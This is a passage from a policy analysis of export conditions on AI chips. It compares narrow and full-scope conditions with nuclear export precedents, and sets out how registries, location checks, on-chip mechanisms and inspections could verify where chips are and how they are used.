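5. A supplier should therefore limit itself to conditions on its own chips, where it has a clearer right to set terms.

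Nuclear suppliers protected themselves from their own rules. Stewart finds that in 1975 Britain had three objectives for the common guidelines: they had to be acceptable to all participants, leave Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state unaffected, and place no unnecessary burdens on its nuclear industry. The guidelines of the 1970s accordingly applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons.

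The United States does not require its own companies to get a licence for a large training run, so it would struggle to justify asking China to require one. According to Chinese accounts cited by CNA, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 that relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Beijing could quote that phrase in any negotiation over one-sided terms.

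But narrow rules also provoke this objection. The US rule of November 2026 on rented compute mainly concerns American chips, but China's foreign ministry still called it "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry complained of interference in trade between Chinese companies and other countries (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). If the complaint is that suppliers don't follow their own rules, suppliers could start following them without narrowing the scope.

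### Partial coverage

The last argument accepts that full scope would be better if recipients agreed to it:

1. A recipient may refuse a full-scope condition, and the supplier then covers none of its compute.
2. The same recipient would probably accept a condition on the imported chips.
3. It is better to cover some of its compute than none.
4. The supplier should therefore ask for the narrow condition.

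Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents of its own and wants to import 50,000 more. If it accepts an item-specific condition, the supplier's terms cover 50,000 of its 150,000, or a third. If the supplier insists on full scope and the state refuses, the supplier's terms cover none.

With or without the sale, the state has 100,000 H100-equivalents that no condition covers. The covered share rises from zero to a third only because the sale adds 50,000 covered chips to the total. The sale may be worth making for commercial or diplomatic reasons, but it puts no existing chips under new rules. If the imports free domestic chips for restricted work, the state has more compute for that work than before.

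The case for binding only exported chips is stronger if the buyer would otherwise have used smuggled chips. If 20,000 of the imports replace smuggled chips the buyer would have bought, the supplier reduces the number of uncovered chips by 20,000. The case is also stronger if the narrow deal later leads to a wider one.

The nuclear suppliers made such a deal in 1975, when France would not accept full-scope conditions. They agreed on peaceful-use promises, physical protection and restraint in selling the most sensitive technology. These were real gains, but the partial deal also made it easier to stop negotiating. Joseph Nye, the American official responsible for non-proliferation, foresaw that once the guidelines were public, France could resist further meetings by arguing that the group had finished its work. The full group did not meet for about 14 years, during which Pakistan built its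 enrichment plant.

### Exemptions for old contracts and for safety

In nuclear trade, governments found several compromises between item-specific and full-scope conditions, and chip suppliers could adapt most of them. The easiest to copy is the exemption for existing contracts. A supplier could apply a full-scope condition to new orders while still delivering chips that customers had already bought on the old terms. Buyers would be less likely to refuse the condition because they wouldn't lose chips they had planned around, and the supplier would show that it keeps its contracts.

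The November rule on rented compute gives existing data centres only 90 days to get a licence, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. A somewhat longer period would be reasonable for chips on order, but the exemption need not last as long as those for reactors, because chips become outdated within a few years.

Deciding what counts as a contract is difficult. If every H200 order that Chinese companies had placed by January 2026 had qualified, the exemption would have covered more than two million chips, over twice the median estimate of China's domestic compute. China stretched a similar exemption to cover new reactors at Chashma. A chip supplier could prevent such stretching by publishing a list of exempt orders, with quantities and final delivery dates, and including only those the buyer had paid for before the announcement.

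A safety exception would let the supplier keep sending certain items even if the recipient refused or broke the wider terms. For chips, these might include security updates, replacements for failed parts, and the hardware that a hospital or power grid needs to keep running. This would address part of the recipient's worry about leverage, since the supplier could no longer threaten essential services.

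But replacement parts also keep a training cluster running, just as Russian fuel kept the Tarapur reactors running. The supplier could require the buyer to return each failed chip before it receives a new one, and limit the exception to named civilian services. Requiring an outside body to agree that an item is essential would be better still, and the nuclear clause never did this.

### Copied technology and military sites

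A condition modeled on the nuclear clause on copied plants would be easier to justify than full scope. A supplier that sold chip designs or manufacturing equipment could require the buyer to accept the same rules for every chip it later made with them. To avoid arguments about who invented what, the supplier and buyer could agree that all chips of the same type count as copies for a fixed period. Five years seems more suitable for chips than the 20 that nuclear suppliers chose.

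This clause answers part of the reciprocity objection, because the supplier makes claims only on what its own technology helped to produce. It also leaves a recipient free to develop chips independently. But this gives factories another reason to replace American equipment, and China has already set them a target of replacing all foreign equipment. The clause also depends on a promise made at the time of sale, so it would do little about equipment Chinese factories already own.

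A declared split between civil and military sites, like the one India agreed to, is the most direct answer to the security objection. The recipient would list its civilian data centres, including those with domestic chips, and open them to checks, but leave military sites off the list. The supplier would get checks on domestic compute that an item-specific condition leaves out, and the recipient would not have to reveal its most sensitive work.

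How much this achieves depends on the compute left off the list. If a state has 100,000 domestic H100-equivalents and lists 70,000, the other 30,000 could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. India's separation plan had the same weakness, and the weakness is worse for data centres because a civilian site can send a trained model to a military one as a file. The two governments could cap the total compute at unlisted sites and forbid transfers of chips to them. The supplier would then need a way to check the cap without entering the sites.

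### Size thresholds and a widening scope

A size threshold would apply the wider rules only to large buyers. The US draft of March 2026 had three levels, according to Fudan University's account of press reports. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest rules, larger projects would have needed prior approval, and a company with more than 200,000 would have needed security assurances from its government. A supplier could keep these levels but change their requirements. Small buyers would accept conditions on the chips alone, medium ones would declare all their compute, and the largest sales would require the recipient's government to adopt national rules.

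The threshold lowers costs for most buyers, which helps with leverage, and keeps inspectors away from small companies' secrets. Belfield makes a similar case for rules on training runs. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and compliance would cost them little compared with the run itself.

But the threshold has to be low enough to matter. By processing power, 200,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 680,000 H100s, more than 20 times the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Buyers can still evade a low threshold by splitting their orders. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that smugglers can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. It proposed cutting one licence-free allowance, since abolished, from 1,700 to 200 H100-equivalents per company per year for chips without approved security features. A smuggler who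 wanted 29,000 would then have needed 145 shell companies instead of 18, which would be harder to hide but still possible.

The scope could also widen as domestic compute grows. A state with no chip industry would accept item-specific conditions now and promise that national rules would apply to all its chips once domestic compute passed a set level. This answers the leverage argument well, because the state gives up little when it makes the promise. The arrangement also reduces the incentive to build a small chip industry to get around the conditions.

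The trigger should be an absolute amount, perhaps the 29,000 H100-equivalents in the example, rather than a share of the state's total compute. If it were 10% of the total, a state that had imported 900,000 H100-equivalents could build nearly 100,000 of its own before the wider rules applied, enough for three runs like the one in the example at once.

The supplier would need reports on domestic chips from the start, or it wouldn't know when the recipient had reached the trigger. The recipient would also have to keep its promise just when its own chips had made the supplier less important. The supplier could ask the recipient to put the promise into law in advance, so that its government would have to repeal the law to escape it. This compromise comes too late for China, because its domestic compute is already far above any sensible trigger.

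### Matching commitments by suppliers

A supplier could accept at home the same conditions it asks of recipients. For example, if the United States wanted China to register every training run above 10²⁶ operations or admit inspectors to its civilian data centres, it would do the same. This is the best answer to the reciprocity objection, and it would make the rules easier to defend as a safety measure.

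Secrecy remains a problem even if both countries make matching commitments. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, mutual inspection works only if both sides can reveal enough to show compliance without endangering their own security. The United States might find it as hard as China would to open its military data centres to inspectors. The two governments would probably exempt those sites, so the agreement would cover civilian AI in both countries but not the military work that each fears most.

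The commitments would also be hard to enforce equally. A recipient that broke its promise could lose access to chips, but most recipients could do little to a supplier that broke its own. China is an exception because it controls minerals that American industry needs. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Smaller importers would have to act together or rely on the supplier's own courts and legislature to hold it to its word.

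## What it takes to verify each scope

A supplier has to check that the chips it knows about are where they should be and that their owners use them as agreed. It may also have to check that the recipient has no other chips. The IAEA also separates these tasks, by asking whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

An item-specific condition mostly requires counting the exported chips, while a full-scope condition requires counting every AI chip in the country and searching for hidden ones. Accounting for all the declared chips is little evidence that no others are hidden. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors verified Iraq's declared nuclear material but did not detect its secret weapons program.

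### Counting exported chips

The simplest tool is a registry in which the exporter records each chip's serial number, buyer and destination, and the buyer reports any move, sale or failure. This lets a supplier account for chips more exactly than the IAEA can account for plutonium. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 H200s, receives 2,000 and sends back 150 that failed, it should have 11,850. If inspectors find 11,800, then 50 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the gap.

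Inspectors don't need to see every chip. If 5% were missing, a check of 60 serial numbers chosen at random would reveal at least one gap about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The visit has to be a surprise, though, because an owner with a month's notice could borrow chips to replace missing ones. Someone could also copy a serial number onto another chip. A stronger check is attestation, in which the chip uses its secret key to sign a reply that no other chip could produce.

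### Locating them from a distance

A supplier can also check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km from the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's key.

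On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates the chips' locations from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the two million H200s that Chinese companies alone had ordered by January. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply.

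The software works with the H200's generation of chips but offers attestation only for the two later generations, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. The checks are therefore weaker for the best chips that Washington has licensed for China.

Location checks are also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a bank's data centre from an army's in the same city. If a chip stops replying, the supplier knows something is wrong but not where the chip has gone.

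A chip's location does not show who is using it. For rented chips, cloud companies' billing records are more useful because they already show how many chips each customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. It also describes software that used signs such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. But the tests involved cooperative data centres, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

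### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some of these checks for exported American chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

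Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that the Michigan congressman offered in June, shows how the scheme would work. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips. Several kinds would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from a reliable company, normally an American one that controls the chips, that it can account for all of them;
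- timed signals of the kind described above;
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help to verify a later treaty. She also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that the deadline for the first mechanisms was 180 days in the original bill. Rehman says she has no legal expertise, but these criticisms seem right. Making the record optional and announcing inspections in advance would make both much less useful.

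Industry has disputed whether the signals would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia. The company's announcement about neoclouds is better evidence that at least basic tracking is feasible.

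The government would not need many more staff. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee's version would require ten people and cost a total of $12 million up to 2031. Their tasks would include writing rules, processing licences and finding unlicensed exporters. The estimate does not mention a team of inspectors abroad, so companies would probably do most of the checking.

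The Act would not require anyone to count Chinese chips, but Huawei's success could still help end the checks on Nvidia's chips. Under Huizenga's text, the department could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips that lack the required mechanisms.

### Mechanisms on the chip

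A chip's location and identity don't reveal what it computes. Engineers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, to fill this gap. A second processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, inside a sealed case that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This processor could count the chip's operations, sign a statement that no training run had exceeded a limit, or stop an unapproved run.

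No working version existed when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April 2026. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. If they started in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. H100s already have counters for operations and power, which a supplier could adapt sooner. But the counters were designed to find faults, and software on the machine can access them, so they suit an operator willing to cooperate.

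A recipient also has to trust the device. In *Part III* of a report on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body oversee the factories and test about one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the body would have a 63% chance of testing at least one, so tampering on that scale would be risky. With ten compromised devices, the chance falls to about 1%, and a thief may need to compromise only one to extract a model's weights.

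*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends aiming for devices that show whether someone has tampered with them, like the seals the IAEA puts on containers, instead of devices that nobody can break. This is more realistic, but it requires someone to inspect the devices in person.

### Chips from an unwilling designer

A chip has a verification mechanism only if its designer builds one in. The US government can require one as a condition of Nvidia's export licences, but it issues no licence for a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. If Huawei added a mechanism, it would know the design and hold the keys, so an American inspector would have little reason to believe the readings. Huawei could also leave the mechanism out of some chips.

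Aarne and Petrie suggest ways for rivals to share the work. Each side could supply its own guard processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Or each side could make the sealed cases for the other's chips. They don't think the two sides could make each other's guard processors in the same way, because a hidden flaw might let one side restrict the other's chips. China's regulator already worries about remote shutdown in American chips, so it would probably be reluctant to allow American guard processors in Chinese ones.

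Both arrangements work only if the designer wants to prove something. Neither covers chips already in use, including the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies. Inspectors would have to register those chips and monitor them in other ways.

### Checking a whole country

A supplier with a full-scope condition would start by asking the recipient to declare all its AI chips and data centres. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes a confidential hardware inventory modelled on the lists of nuclear material that operators submit to the IAEA. It would cover chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment at each data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. An export condition could partly replace that power, since the supplier could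 refuse to sell without the list.

Inspectors would then compare the declaration with what factories produce. A factory that declares a million AI chips but has bought enough high-bandwidth memory for 1.2 million would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could make similar comparisons using wafers and manufacturing machines. Chip factories are large and few, so inspectors can find them, but they would have to count the chips very accurately. If Huawei's 2026 output matches Epoch AI's estimate, a 3.3% counting error would amount to 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

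Power and satellite data can help find undeclared data centres. A cluster of 29,000 H100s would draw about 40 megawatts, if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. Electricity companies would notice that, and infrared images might show the waste heat. A cluster of 290 would draw 0.4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories. Even a large reading doesn't prove AI training, because weather models and other scientific computing also use a lot of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

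People are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues propose that governments interview AI researchers, protect whistleblowers and demand inspections of suspected sites. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected over illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards could work well against smugglers, but an engineer who reports on their own army takes a much greater risk.

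Some of this work can be done without anyone's permission. Twice a day, the IAEA collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts in a database, which its analysts sort by country and facility. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar database for AI. Epoch AI's directory of data centres, which lists Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, already serves part of that purpose.

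The IAEA compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and with outside sources like these. Any one method may miss a hidden data centre, but to escape them all, its owner would have to keep it out of power records, supplier accounts, satellite images and engineers' conversations. The methods are not fully independent, though, because a government that controls the electricity company, the chip factory and the press could falsify the evidence for several of them.

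### How much hidden compute could be found

Published estimates of smuggled chips give some idea of how well outsiders can measure undeclared compute today. ChinaTalk's 90% range for smuggled compute in China is about 1.15 million H100-equivalents wide, or 40 times the 29,000 chips the 100-day run would need. Outsiders can tell that the hidden stock is large, but not whether it has grown by that many chips.

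Identified cases account for far fewer chips. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $800 million would buy about 26,000, or 6% of ChinaTalk's median. However, the $800 million is a minimum, and buyers may have paid more per chip or chosen other chips.

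Investigations also take a long time. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents had investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. A hidden data centre could have completed three 100-day runs in the meantime.

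Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about a treaty. They consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. But they assume that the United States and China both want to find hidden chips and that their police and intelligence agencies will help. They also assume that few companies make the chips and that training methods don't change much. A supplier imposing a condition on a reluctant recipient would lack the most important of these advantages, a shared desire to find hidden chips.

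The speed of detection is as important as its likelihood. Suppose all the methods together have a 5% chance each month of exposing a hidden site. The chance of finding it is then 46% within a year, but only 16% during a 100-day run. Inspectors would need about a 50% chance each month to have a 90% chance of finding it during the run.

### A significant quantity of compute

The IAEA bases its detection goals on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. Based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent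 fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

Unlike a quantity of plutonium, a compute equivalent has to include time, because a chip does more computation the longer it runs. A small hidden cluster can do as much as a large one if it runs for longer. The table converts several published thresholds for training runs into H100-equivalents, assuming as before that developers get 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed.

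| Operations in the run | Source of the threshold | H100-equivalents for a run of 100 days | H100-equivalents for a run of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 3 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban | 290 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: extra duties for developers | 2,900 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | Belfield: government oversight | 29,000 | 8,000 |

Cluster-size thresholds differ even more. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Governments would have to agree on the danger before they could agree on a significant quantity. For a supplier that shares Belfield's concern, 8,000 H100-equivalents seems a better figure than 29,000, since a secret project may well be willing to take a year.

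That figure would not last, because developers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute, whereas plutonium's physical properties don't change. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days now would take about 1,100 in three years. After seven years it would take 13, fewer than the MIRI draft would monitor. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, but the number of hidden chips that inspectors have to find could shrink faster than inspection methods improve.

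Timely detection is harder for compute in another way, because a violation doesn't require removing anything from a declared site. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If inspectors came every three months, a company could carry out the forbidden run between visits and still have every chip in place when they arrived. The MIRI draft therefore begins with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. Late detection is also less useful for compute. An agency that finds stolen plutonium can take it back, but the owner of a new model may already have copied its weights.

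### Which scopes a supplier can check

| Scope | Possible now | Needs better tools | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Counting chips, with rough location | Proof of what each chip computed | The buyer |
| Model | Cloud records of who rented the chips | Proof of which chips trained a model, and a way to trace copies | The buyer and later holders of the weights |
| Data centre | Counting chips of every make and metering power | Proof of what the domestic chips computed | The operator |
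| Company | Auditing declared sites and purchases | A search for chips held through other firms | The company and the governments where it operates |
| Technology | Records of the supplier's sales and servicing | Accurate counts of what foreign factories make | The factories and their government |
| Full scope | Finding the largest sites | A reliable search for smaller ones, and proof of use on domestic chips | The recipient's government |

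The data-centre scope takes little more work to check than the chip scope. An inspector counting H200s can also count the Huawei chips in the next row, if the operator agrees. The model scope is harder to check than its narrow coverage suggests, because a model's weights don't reliably show which chips produced them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods.

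Today, a supplier could check a full-scope declaration for the largest data centres if the recipient let inspectors in. That would help prevent runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but it would not be enough for the limits in the MIRI draft, where a few hundred chips matter.

Better tools would reduce how much inspectors need to see, which might make some governments more willing to admit them, but inspectors would still need a government's consent. A satellite can show that an army has built a large data centre, and power records can show that it is in heavy use. Without access to the chips, the supplier wouldn't know whether the army was training a model or forecasting the weather.
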